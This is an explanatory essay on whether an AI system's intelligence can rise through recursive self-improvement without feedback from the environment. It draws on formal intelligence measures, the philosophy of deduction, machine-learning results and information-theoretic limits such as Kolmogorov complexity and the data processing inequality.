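# Can intelligence be raised step by step without feedback from the environment?

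## What is being asked, and what counts as feedback?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that a machine could improve itself in ways that also make it better at the next improvement. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued about it since the middle of the twentieth century, and much of the argument is about what each improvement needs. The process can run as fast as the hardware allows if computation is enough, but if every step also needs an experiment, a sale or a conversation, the process has to wait for those to happen, and a machine cut off from them might not improve at all. Intelligence here means the ability to do well across many different tasks, including tasks new to the system. "Feedback from the environment" strictly means a signal whose content comes from the world outside the system.

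A program with only the rules of chess and no connection to the outside world can play against itself, and the rules determine the result of every game. They also imply everything that can follow from a move, and therefore whether the move is good, so the program lacks only time and a good way of searching. A second program, equally isolated, is trying to learn how people react to jokes. It can write a million jokes and rewrite each of them a hundred times without finding out whether anyone would laugh. Whether a pun on a dead politician's name amuses or offends depends on the people who hear it, and the program can't discover their reaction through more computation.

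The contrast between the chess program and the joke program is a little less sharp than it seems. The chess program cannot find out how a particular grandmaster tends to make mistakes when short of time, because that is a fact about a person. The joke program would do far better if it started with a library of comedy transcripts that marked the laughter, since it could keep finding patterns in them long after it stopped receiving new ones. An isolated system's potential therefore depends heavily on the information it has when the isolation begins.

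### What a higher level would be

To say that a system has become more intelligent, one needs a scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one that is meant to cover any machine whatever. An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back what the agent perceives, including a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's success in a single environment μ is the total reward it can expect to collect there, written V(π, μ) for an agent π. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of these successes:

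Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count much more than complicated ones.

Legg and Hutter defend the weights by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, but a fourth-degree polynomial that passes through the same four numbers gives 58. Both answers fit the data, so choosing between them requires a prior, an assumption the learner holds before seeing any data. Legg and Hutter build a prior for simplicity into their definition, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*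 (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some merit, because a different set of weights could put the same two agents in the opposite order.

With these weights, the ranking is roughly what one would hope for. An agent that acts at random sits near the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which action earned a reward after which observation scores higher than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter then improve this learner step by step. To illustrate one step, they describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward now, while climbing earns nothing now but much more on the next turn. An agent that considers only the next reward keeps resting, apart from an occasional random climb. An agent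 that keeps the same kind of table but adds up the next two rewards will climb, and it scores higher because it makes better use of equally detailed records. So a purely internal change can raise intelligence on this definition, although in this example the two researchers, not the agent, thought of the change.

AIXI is at the top of the scale. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history so far and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can build AIXI or measure a system's exact Υ. The formula defines "more intelligent", but measuring intelligence in practice requires rougher tests.

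François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to any single absolute scale. Human ability, on this view, is broad but still specialised. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points on a page with little effort, yet when the task is to find the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. Chollet therefore ties intelligence to a stated range of tasks and defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over that range. Each task contributes, schematically,

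skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information built into the system at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that would still have to be worked out given the starting system and the shortest program that did perfectly in training. If that program is already good enough for the task, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing, however well the system performs. Skill is only the output, so superb chess play does not show whether the program came from an intelligent learner or from the work of many engineers.

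*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet claims little more than that, and offers his definition as a useful one among several.

The two definitions can give different results for an isolated system. Suppose a machine spends a year working out solutions to a thousand tasks and stores them. Its score under Legg and Hutter's definition rises, since it will collect more reward whenever it meets one of those tasks. Under Chollet's, the stored solutions count as priors and make the tasks less novel to the machine, so its score on them may well fall. Suppose instead that the machine rewrites its own learning procedure so that it learns as much from ten examples as it used to from a thousand. That would be a gain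 under either definition, and it is what people usually mean by a higher level of intelligence. Getting better only at chess would count for little under either.

Both definitions score a system by how well it performs on tasks, but this does not mean it must encounter those tasks to improve. An exam measures what a student knows, even if the student worked it out alone.

### Observation, exact check and self-judgement

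A system that changes itself needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and the signals it might use get their content from different sources.

An observation gives an agent information from outside itself. In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing two heads wins 81% of the time. A player who has never seen the coins can work out with simple algebra that, if both have the same chance of heads, the best guess is two heads when that chance is above two thirds, no heads when it is below one third, and one head in between. The player can reach this complete strategy by thought alone, but has to watch the coins land to learn which case applies.

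An exact check is a test by a fixed rule that runs inside the machine. The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate. A compiler rejects code that breaks the grammar of the programming language, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by the permitted rules of logic. The system running such a test may not know the result beforehand, but the result does not depend on the state of the world. An exact check also covers only what its rule tests. A compiler, for example, does not check whether the code is useful.

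Self-judgement is a score that a system gives its own output. A language model (a program trained to predict text) might answer the same arithmetic question forty times and treat the most frequent answer as correct, or prefer the answers to which it assigns the highest probability. No separate rule checks the answers, so if the model makes the same mistake every time, its answers will agree and it will treat the wrong one as correct.

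Much of the machine-learning literature calls feedback external if it comes from outside the model, whether or not it comes from the environment, and readers who miss this will take its results to mean more than they do. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) sorts the ways in which language models revise their answers. It uses "intrinsic" for a model that comments on its own responses, and groups programs that execute code and proof assistants with search engines and human feedback under "external information". *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, also lists compilers and a proof checker under "external feedback". But a search engine returns text that somebody wrote about the world, while a proof checker returns a result that follows from the rules and the proof, and would be the same if the checker were cut off from the world.

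The difference affects what we can conclude from a well-known result. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of its day could not improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers, and recommended external feedback where valid feedback is available. Its examples of such feedback include the results of running code, calculators and search engines. For those models, the finding is evidence against self-judgement but not evidence that they needed to observe the world, since an exact check might have been enough.

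The older vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, can mislead in a similar way. Legg and Hutter count chess as an environment, and Chollet counts it as a task whose scoring function returns "feedback". In that technical sense, a program that plays chess against itself constantly gets feedback from its environment. The answer to whether it can improve without feedback is then trivially no, and the more interesting question is about observation.

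A machine can run without human help and still be corrected. A weather program that downloads each morning's temperatures and adjusts its forecasts may run for years without anyone touching it, but the temperatures correct it every day. A chess program doesn't need a person either, because the rules of the game correct it at the end of every game. A language model that trains on the answers it rates highest also runs without human help, but its only correction comes from its own ratings. Reports that a machine "taught itself" something usually establish that no person was involved, but not where the correction came from.

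### How the question arose

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing held that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. He thought a person has to live among other people and absorb their techniques for about the first twenty years of life, and may then perhaps make a few discoveries. This is often a good description of people, but it settles less about machines, because what a young person absorbs is largely accumulated technique, and a machine could receive a great deal of that at once as stored text. Turing's remark leaves room for a machine that has absorbed these techniques and then carries on alone.

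The argument for runaway improvement came from the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which is better known, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. These could presumably do the same, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

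For the question in this report, the weak point in Good's argument is the premise about design. If designing a better machine also takes laboratory work, then surpassing everyone at thinking is not enough. Good's own text gives reason to suspect that it does take such work. The machine Good expected would have senses and a means of acting, would learn from experience by reward and punishment, and would need teaching rather as a child does. Its designers would find the right settings by "speculation, theory, and experiment", and it might improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Such a machine interacts with its environment, so Good should not be cited as having argued that an isolated machine would produce an intelligence explosion.

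*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a 2011 page on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes an objection from Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld-computer company Palm. He holds that experience and training largely define intelligence, so even a very clever machine would need time to learn each field. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* answers that intelligence, understood as the power to optimise, need not require learning from the external world, and that even if it did, a machine spread across the internet could learn through billions of copies at once. The page offers no support for the first claim, and the second grants that observation may be necessary and disputes only how slow learning would be.

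Also in 2011, Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, published *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. The essay argues that real discovery owes much to luck and that general intelligence is largely a product of interaction between an agent and its environment. Kruel concedes that a system with unlimited computing power might in principle acquire various abilities by induction, and mentions AIXI as the usual proof of concept. But real machines have limited computing power, so they must rely on "slow environmental feedback" and make decisions under uncertainty. If anything, Kruel concedes too much, since even AIXI learns which environment it is in only from what it perceives there.

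Kruel illustrates the argument with a computer emulation of an adult human mind that wants to become a pick-up artist and has only an internet connection. It would need some kind of avatar, and then it would have to wait for other people to respond. Kruel also asks, rhetorically, why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from nothing but the rules. Programs have since done so, so the argument was wrong about chess, but it still holds for the social case. Kruel treated the two as instances of one difficulty, but they rely on different signals. Seduction, like comedy, depends on observations of people, while chess needs only an exact check that a machine can run millions of times an hour.

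### Three questions to keep apart

The question "Can a system become more intelligent on its own?" combines at least three questions, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

The question could be about whether performance can rise without feedback, whether knowledge of the world can, or whether the rise can continue. In the Two Coins Game, a player who does the algebra beforehand will do better than one who doesn't, but no amount of algebra will show how these particular coins are weighted. The improvement also stops almost at once, because after the player finds the thresholds at one third and two thirds, there is nothing left to work out. Chess offers vastly more to work out, though still a finite amount. Showing that a first step is possible does not establish whether the design of minds is more like the coins, more like chess, or has no such end at all.

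## Can reasoning alone teach a system anything new?

A player who works out the best strategy for the Two Coins Game seems to learn something, even though the strategy already followed from the rules. In logic, the deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Anyone who accepts Euclid's axioms is committed to Pythagoras's theorem and to countless theorems that nobody has written down. Deduction can uncover these theorems but can't go outside the closure, so it is hard to see how a proof could teach anything new.

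### The scandal of deduction

The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel turned this difficulty into a paradox, described in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (D'Agostino, 2013). An inference is invalid if its premises do not contain the conclusion, and useless if they do, because the conclusion then offers nothing new. The logician Jaakko Hintikka later called this a "scandal of deduction", alongside the older scandal that philosophers had never solved the problems of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to general rules.

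In the 1950s, Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel defined the information in a statement as the set of possibilities it excludes. Tomorrow may be wet or dry, and windy or calm, which gives four possibilities. "It will rain" excludes two of them, and "it will rain and be windy" excludes three. "It will rain or it won't" excludes none, so it contains no information. A valid conclusion excludes only possibilities that its premises already exclude, so it adds no information, however long the proof.

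Carl Hempel accepted this result. He held that a theorem adds nothing objective to the axioms and is at most "psychologically new", because people had not noticed that they were already committed to it. Hintikka objected that this would make all of mathematics a course of therapy for mental blocks. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) quotes Michael Dummett, who thought it nonsense that mathematicians merely write down what they already know.

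Hintikka's own solution was to distinguish two amounts of information in the same statement, surface information and depth information. Hintikka explains in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* that some of the possibilities a statement seems to leave open are actually impossible, but it takes inference to discover this. Surface information is what the statement excludes while those possibilities still count as open, and depth information is what it excludes once they are eliminated. Deduction can increase surface information but never changes depth information.

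According to D'Agostino and Larese (2023), in *Hintikka on the informativeness of logical deduction*, Hintikka located the increase in certain inferences about relations, where the reasoner has to bring new individuals into the argument to get from the premises to the conclusion. A puzzle that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo uses gives a rough idea of this kind of step. Its premises are that everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and that Sarah loves Taylor Swift. It follows that Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris, though few people see this at once. Sarah loves someone, so everyone loves Sarah, including Harris. Harris therefore loves someone too, so everyone loves Harris, including Trump. To follow this argument, the reasoner has to consider whether Harris loves Sarah, although neither the premises nor the conclusion mentions the two together.

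The distinction also fits the fact that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it follows from given premises. Nobody can therefore compute depth information in general, and Hintikka thought it close to absurd to measure what people know by a quantity they cannot find out. But his solution gives no information gain at all for deductions in propositional logic, the simpler logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Sequoiah-Grayson (2008), in *The Scandal of Deduction*, objects that Hintikka's measure covers only a restricted set of deductions.

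D'Agostino and Floridi fill the gap by considering how much computation an inference takes. A truth table decides any question in propositional logic by listing every combination of true and false. A table for twenty simple statements has about a million rows, and one for a hundred has more than 10^30. Shortcuts often help, but most computer scientists accept the conjecture that no method is fast in every case. If a machine could not derive a conclusion from its premises in the lifetime of the universe, it is odd to say that whoever has the premises already has the information.

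D'Agostino and Floridi measure difficulty by the number of suppositions a reasoner has to hold at once. Say a letter is in the desk or in the safe. Someone who learns that it isn't in the desk can conclude that it is in the safe without supposing anything. Now say instead that Ruth has read the letter if it is in the desk, and has also read it if it is in the safe. To prove that Ruth has read it, a reasoner has to assume that the letter is in the desk and draw the conclusion, then assume that it is in the safe and draw the same conclusion. Neither assumption follows from the premises, and D'Agostino and Floridi call such a temporary assumption "virtual information".

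An inference has depth 0 if it needs no virtual information, meaning nothing has to be supposed beyond what is given. On this account, only depth-0 inferences are truly uninformative, however long they are. One example has seven premises and eleven further steps, and its depth is still 0. Inferences of depth 1 need one supposition at a time, those of depth 2 need a supposition inside a supposition, and so on. For a problem of size n, a machine can check everything up to depth k in a number of steps that grows no faster than n^(2k+2). If n is 100, and constant factors are ignored, that is ten thousand steps at depth 0, a hundred million at depth 1 and a trillion at depth 2. Every fixed depth is manageable in principle, but the number of steps rises steeply with depth, and full propositional logic sets no limit on depth. A system that acquires more computing power, or a better way of choosing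 what to suppose, can reach conclusions that it could not reach before.

Sagüillo argues in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction* (2014) that talk of two kinds of information only causes confusion. On this view, there is only one kind, the premises contain all of it from the start, and deduction increases a person's knowledge of what they contain. Sagüillo treats inference as something people do, separate from the implication between statements. This seems right as a point about the word "information", but Sagüillo still agrees that the reasoner gains knowledge and doesn't just feel differently, which is what matters for an isolated machine.

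Ippoliti (2024), in *Deduction and ampliativity*, points out that proving a theorem again can be useful, which the view of mathematics as deduction from axioms does not fully explain. A second proof establishes no new theorem, but it may supply a method that works on other problems. For a system trying to get better at reasoning, that method may be more valuable than the theorem.

### Gaining knowledge and gaining speed

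Computer scientists met the same puzzle when they tried to define learning. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) starts from an idea of Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research. Newell's idea was that one can describe a program by its goals and knowledge, assume that it acts rationally on both, and ignore how it works inside. He called this the knowledge level. A program described this way knows everything that follows logically from what it holds. By this standard, the isolated chess program of the previous section knows how to play perfectly before its first game, however badly it plays in practice.

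Some learning improves a system's performance without changing what it knows, in Newell's sense. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning. An example is LEX, a program of the early 1980s that solved problems in symbolic integration, a branch of calculus. It began with the standard rules and a slow, exhaustive way of applying them. After each problem, it identified which moves had led to a solution and formed rules of thumb about when to try each one. With practice it became much faster, but given enough time, it could have solved every solvable problem from the start.

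In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich gives a test for whether a program lacks knowledge or only speed. If the program would act correctly with unlimited time and memory, it already has the knowledge. A chess program with no rule about repeated positions would still allow unintended draws by repetition however long it computed, so it lacks a piece of knowledge.

In another of Dietterich's examples, a program has to judge whether it is safe to stack one object on another. Its built-in theory lets it prove the answer for any pair, but slowly. Someone shows it an object of volume 3 and density 2 that sits safely on one of volume 5 and density 4. The program proves why this is safe and keeps the general part of the proof as a quick rule: multiply volume by density for each object, and put the lighter on the heavier. The program could already have proved everything the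 example showed, but the example directed it to a consequence worth working out, among the endless number available. So an observation can help even when it adds no knowledge, and a machine without observations needs another way to choose which consequences to pursue.

A system learns at the knowledge level when it gains knowledge that did not follow from what it already had. The simplest way is for someone to tell it. For example, a database that contains only the facts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man cannot determine whether Homer is mortal until a user enters that Homer is a man. A purely deductive system can gain such knowledge only from outside.

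The other way is an inductive leap, a general conclusion that the evidence suggests but does not prove. In Dietterich's example, a program called AQ11 is given three objects. A small red square and a big black circle are pretty, and a small black circle is not. AQ11 may produce the rule "everything big or red is pretty". "Everything big or square is pretty" fits the examples just as well, but only the first rule counts a small red circle as pretty. Both rules are logically possible, so the choice depends on the program's built-in preferences and the order in which it searches. AQ11 made the same sort of leap from 290 diseased soybean plants to a set of rules for diagnosing fifteen diseases.

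A system can leap to new beliefs without any connection to the world at the time. Dietterich imagines a program that generates random strings of bits, reads each one as a sentence of logic if it can, and adopts any sentence that does not contradict what it already believes. The program needs no input, yet it keeps gaining beliefs that do not follow from the ones it began with. Dietterich counts this as knowledge-level learning, so learning in this sense need not produce true beliefs. If the program started with no beliefs about Homer's birthplace, it would adopt "Homer was born on Chios" or its negation, whichever came up first.

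An isolated system with stored data can do much better than that. The joke program from the previous section could find in its transcripts that audiences laugh less at a pun when they have just heard another one. If this rule were true, it would be new knowledge about people, but deduction from the transcripts couldn't prove it. The program can test the rule on transcripts it has held back, but once it has used those, it has no new cases to test.

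The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. On Dietterich's definition, a beginner who has just read the rules of chess and a grandmaster who has studied for twenty years both know perfect chess, though the grandmaster surely knows more. Treating the grandmaster as two systems resolves the conflict. One holds the rules and could in principle search every line. The other stores patterns for recognising good and bad positions, and its knowledge grows year by year. The same division applies to a program that plays against itself. The program as a whole learns nothing beyond what the rules imply, but the part that chooses the moves learns a great deal.

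### When a speed-up solves the problem

Making a system only faster can still be a large gain, as Dietterich's illustration shows. A program has to put a list of numbers in ascending order. Its first method is to generate the possible orderings and test each until one passes. A list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so a computer that tested a billion a second might need 77 years. With 30 numbers it might need more than 8 million billion years, far longer than the age of the universe.

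A program that sorts numbers by generating orderings and testing each one can do part of the test while generating them. The smallest number has to come first in any correct answer, so the program can find it, put it first, and never consider an ordering that starts with anything else. It then does the same with the remaining numbers. This standard method, called selection sort, needs 190 comparisons for 20 numbers and 435 for 30. The change requires no new facts, because the program's definition of a sorted list is enough to justify it, and a sufficiently good reasoner could have worked it out from that definition alone.

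The two versions are identical at the knowledge level, since both would sort any list given unlimited time. In practice, only the second can sort 30 numbers. A machine that finds a proof mathematicians have failed to find for a century has made the same kind of gain. Such gains are the strongest reason to take improvement without observation seriously. Under Dietterich's distinction, deduction alone cannot produce new facts about the world, but this does not imply a low limit on how much more a system can do with the facts it has.

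### Galileo's falling stones

Physics offers an apparent counterexample, in which someone learned about nature by thinking. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo attacked the Aristotelian doctrine that heavier bodies fall faster. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of eight, a smaller one falls at a speed of four, and the two are tied together. The small stone should slow the large one, and the large one should speed up the small one, so the pair should fall at a speed between four and eight. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so it should also fall faster than eight. Galileo could see that these predictions contradict each other without dropping a stone.

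So far the argument shows only that some of the assumptions clash. Concluding that all bodies fall alike takes two premises. The first is that the speed of a fall depends only on weight. The second is that two bodies tied together fall no faster than the faster of them and no slower than the slower. Two equal stones fall at the same speed because they weigh the same. Tied together, they must still fall at that speed, so doubling the weight makes no difference. The same reasoning applies to each equal stone added, so a bundle of any number falls as fast as a single stone.

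The philosopher James Robert Brown holds that Galileo gained new knowledge of nature here without new observations. The conclusion is not a truth of logic, since a world where, say, red things fall faster than blue ones would not be contradictory. Brown infers that the mind can sometimes grasp a law of nature directly, much as Plato thought it grasps mathematical objects.

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, replies that a thought experiment is an argument with picturesque details added. Without the stones and the string, Galileo's is a set of premises and a conclusion. The conclusion is only as good as the premises, which rest on earlier experience or on assumption. The red and blue worlds support Norton more than Brown, because Galileo's argument excludes them only through its first premise, that nothing but weight affects how fast a body falls.

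The other premise fails for raindrops. When two drops merge in the air, the bigger drop falls faster than either did before, because its weight has grown by more than the drag on it. Someone who applied Galileo's argument to raindrops would reason correctly and still get the wrong answer. Knowing that the premises hold for stones, or for any body in a vacuum, requires some experience of how things fall. Norton is therefore more convincing about where the knowledge comes from, but Brown's side has a point about discovery. Picturing the string as it tightens may bring to mind a premise that nobody would otherwise have thought to write down, and Norton's account of what justifies the conclusion does not explain how Galileo came up with the argument.

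### People who learn by thinking

Lombrozo's 2024 review, *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, collects cases in which people learn with no new input from outside, and explains them by which information a mind can readily access. For example, it is hard to tell at a glance whether XLVII is divisible by two, but easy once the same number is written as 47. On this account, thinking turns what a person already has into a form that other mental processes can use. A learner with unlimited resources would draw every consequence of a fact as soon as it arrived, but people have to work out consequences as the need arises.

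A mind may reason from something that was never a belief, such as a habit. Lombrozo describes a child who looks inside each shoe before putting it on, only because the rest of the family does. When someone asks why, the child says there might be spiders. If that is the reason for the custom, the child has just learned something true from a habit. But the information in the habit came from a community that had encountered the spiders.

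Thought experiments can correct physical intuitions in the same way. In one study that Lombrozo describes, people worked through thought experiments about force and motion. Some prompted intuitions that agree with Newton, and others prompted the common mistake that a moving object carries a force that keeps it going. Many participants contradicted themselves, and afterwards they were less likely to make the mistake. After a lifetime of throwing and catching things, they already had both intuitions before the study, and the exercise made the conflict between them visible.

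People can also catch their own errors in reasoning. Researchers asked participants to judge arguments about some logic problems without telling them that a few of the arguments were their own from earlier. Participants rejected about two thirds of their own bad arguments, and rejected bad ones more often than good ones, so their self-judgement was useful. Trying to explain how a zip or a microwave oven works has a more modest effect. People discover that they understand the device less well than they thought, but they don't learn how it works.

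The best-measured case is self-explanation, in which students explain a text or a worked example to themselves. Early studies found that good students did this more than poor ones, but that might only mean that good students like explaining. Later experiments therefore prompted some students to explain and left others to study as usual. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra et al., 2018) pooled 69 such comparisons and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations, which puts the average prompted student ahead of about 70% of unprompted ones. Some of the gain may come from the extra time that explaining takes. All of these students also had the material in front of them, so the experiments show that thinking helps people get more from a text, but they don't show that it can replace the text.

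In mental practice, people rehearse a task in their heads without moving, so they get little feedback from the environment. *Does Mental Practice Enhance Performance?* (Driskell, Copper and Moran, 1994) combined experiments on it and found that people who rehearsed mentally outperformed people who had not practised by about half a standard deviation. Physical practice improved performance by about three quarters of one. *Does mental practice still enhance performance?* (Toth and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on newer studies and found a small positive benefit. Experience mattered in the 1994 results, where beginners gained less from rehearsing physical tasks than from rehearsing mainly mental ones. This fits the idea that rehearsal draws on memory. A pianist already knows how far apart the keys are and what a wrong note sounds like, but somebody who has never touched a piano has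 little to rehearse with.

Perceptual learning, which is sometimes cited as improvement without feedback, can occur without feedback on answers, but the learner still observes the environment. In *Long-term learning in vernier acuity*, Fahle and Edelman (1993) had people judge in which direction one short line was displaced from another that it almost met. The participants' judgements became finer with practice even when nobody told them which answers were right. But every trial gave them a fresh observation of the lines, so they lost much less information than they would have with nothing to look at.

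## Can computation create information?

People can keep thinking about what they have seen after they stop observing. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, sets an exact limit on what they, or a machine, can learn about the world this way.

Suppose a tossed coin lies under a cup. A witness glimpsed it as it landed, and this witness is right nine times in ten. Before hearing the witness, a machine is one bit short of knowing which side is up. The report removes about 0.53 of that bit on average, and this amount is the mutual information between the report and the coin. In general, I(X;W) stands for the mutual information between some data X and a fact W about the outside world. If a machine computes Y from X, with or without random numbers of its own, then

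I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

This is the data processing inequality. The machine can rephrase the report, train a neural network on it or write a thousand imaginary reports in the same style, but none of the results will carry more than 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

The inequality deals in averages over the ways things might have turned out. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, gives a similar result for a single file x and a program f that transforms it:

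K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

The constant c depends on the programming language but not on the file. The proof is to put the shortest program for x in front of the shortest program for f and add a few instructions that pass the output of the first to the second, which then produces f(x). A billion digits of π have very low complexity because a short program prints them. Coin tosses are at the other extreme, since fewer than one string of tosses in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than the string itself.

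*Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay about whether a closed system can improve itself, describes a program that breeds 10^44 artificial organisms and prints the winner of their competition. By one estimate, about that many organisms have ever lived on Earth. The winner is no more complex than the program in Kolmogorov's sense, though it may look far more intricate than its ancestors, because the program is already a complete description of it. The case against self-improvement starts from this fact. If intelligence requires complexity, and a closed system cannot add to its own complexity, then a machine can only become more intelligent by taking something in from outside.

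### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2008, members of the SL4 mailing list tried to make this argument precise. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a model of recursive self-improvement in which the agents receive no outside information on how to improve.

Peter de Blanc showed that complexity can increase slowly even in a closed system. In his example, quoted in McCabe's *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a machine builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher, the copy does the same, and so on. All these machines are different, and only finitely many machines can be as simple as the first, so eventually one must build a machine more complex than itself. The increase is tiny, though, because anyone can reconstruct machine n from the first machine and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down, or about 20 bits for the millionth machine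 and 30 for the billionth.

Mahoney proved much the same for programs that do improve. Yampolskiy (2015) gives the definitions in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. A fixed goal gives each program's output a score. Each program writes a successor that scores higher, and the sequence never ends. Since the programs get no outside help, the first program and the number n again determine the nth program, so complexity grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

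This conclusion is right for some kinds of knowledge. A directory of 100,000 telephone numbers, each with seven random digits, takes about 2.3 million bits to write down. If the first program is a tenth of that size, none of its first billion successors can print the directory, because 30 extra bits are far too few.

The conclusion doesn't apply to skills. Selection sort and the method of testing every ordering, which the previous section compared, are both a few lines long, so their complexities are nearly the same, but only selection sort is fast enough to be practical. Complexity can also rise without any gain in skill. A machine that copied a million bits from a source of random noise would become about a million bits more complex and no better at anything. McCabe similarly argues that the complexity of a billion PCs is probably within a few orders of magnitude of one PC's, but that we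 can infer little from this about how much more a billion PCs can do.

The complexity argument's main omission is running time. The LessWrong discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* points out that a machine could in principle simulate any successor it can build, but the successor may run much faster than the simulation. In a message that Denis (2008) quotes in *A model of RSI*, Mahoney conceded that the definition does not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that would do better with more time.

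### What a formal system cannot prove

Gregory Chaitin found a different kind of limit in the 1970s, which applies to formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and one example is the set theory on which most of mathematics rests. For any formal system that proves only truths, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove any particular string's complexity to be greater than L. Only finitely many strings have complexity of L or less, so almost every statement of this kind is true but has no proof in the system.

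To see why, imagine a program that goes through the system's theorems until it finds one of the form "string y has a complexity greater than a million", and then prints y. The program has to contain the axioms, the number one million and a short search routine, which might come to ten thousand bits. If it found such a theorem, this ten-thousand-bit program would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. That is impossible, so the system has no such theorem.

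*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) supposes, for illustration, that set theory has a complexity of 5,000 bits. Almost all 6,000-bit strings would then be more complex than that, but set theory could not prove this for any of them. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) estimates that L is at most about 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and programming language. L depends on the language used to measure complexity. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), the philosopher Panu Raatikainen objected for this reason to Chaitin's reading of L as a measure of how much information the axioms contain.

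Chaitin's limit applies only to proofs that a particular string is complex, which are a small part of mathematics. An isolated machine can still prove theorems more complex than its own axioms. *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* gives the example of n + 1 = 1 + n, which ordinary arithmetic proves for every number n. Most of these numbers are far more complex than the axioms.

Observation would not help much with such limits either. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes an imaginary light in the sky that flashes on or off to show whether a given program will ever stop, a question that no single program can answer in every case. A machine that could not already work out the answers would have no general way to check the flashes, so it would have to trust them from the start. Looking at real stars is a good way for a machine to find out where it is in the universe, but a closed machine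 with enough memory could learn as much mathematics by simulating an equally large universe.

### An observer with limited time

Neither the data processing inequality nor Kolmogorov complexity accounts for how long a computation takes. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this is why the classical theorems seem to conflict with experience. AlphaZero, for example, learned superhuman chess from the rules alone and ended up with megabytes of information in its network. A short program produced all of it, so by Kolmogorov's measure almost none of it is new. D'Agostino and Floridi made much the same complaint about the classical account of deduction.

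Finzi and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with one that has a time limit T. Suppose somebody wants to send a data set X to a colleague in as few bits as possible. The sender first sends a program P that assigns a probability to every possible data set, and then a code that picks out the actual one. The better the program predicts the data, the shorter this code can be. The best program, P*, is the one that makes the total as small as possible on average, among all those that run within the time limit:

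|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program, and E[log₂ 1/P(X)] is the average length of the code. Epiplexity, written S_T(X), is the length of P*. It measures the structure that this observer can find in the data. Time-bounded entropy, written H_T(X), is the average length of the code that goes with P*, and measures what still looks random to the observer. A thousand coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a thousand bits and almost no epiplexity, since the best program simply treats every outcome as equally likely. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. English text has a good deal of both, because a program can learn spelling and grammar but can't predict exactly what someone will write.

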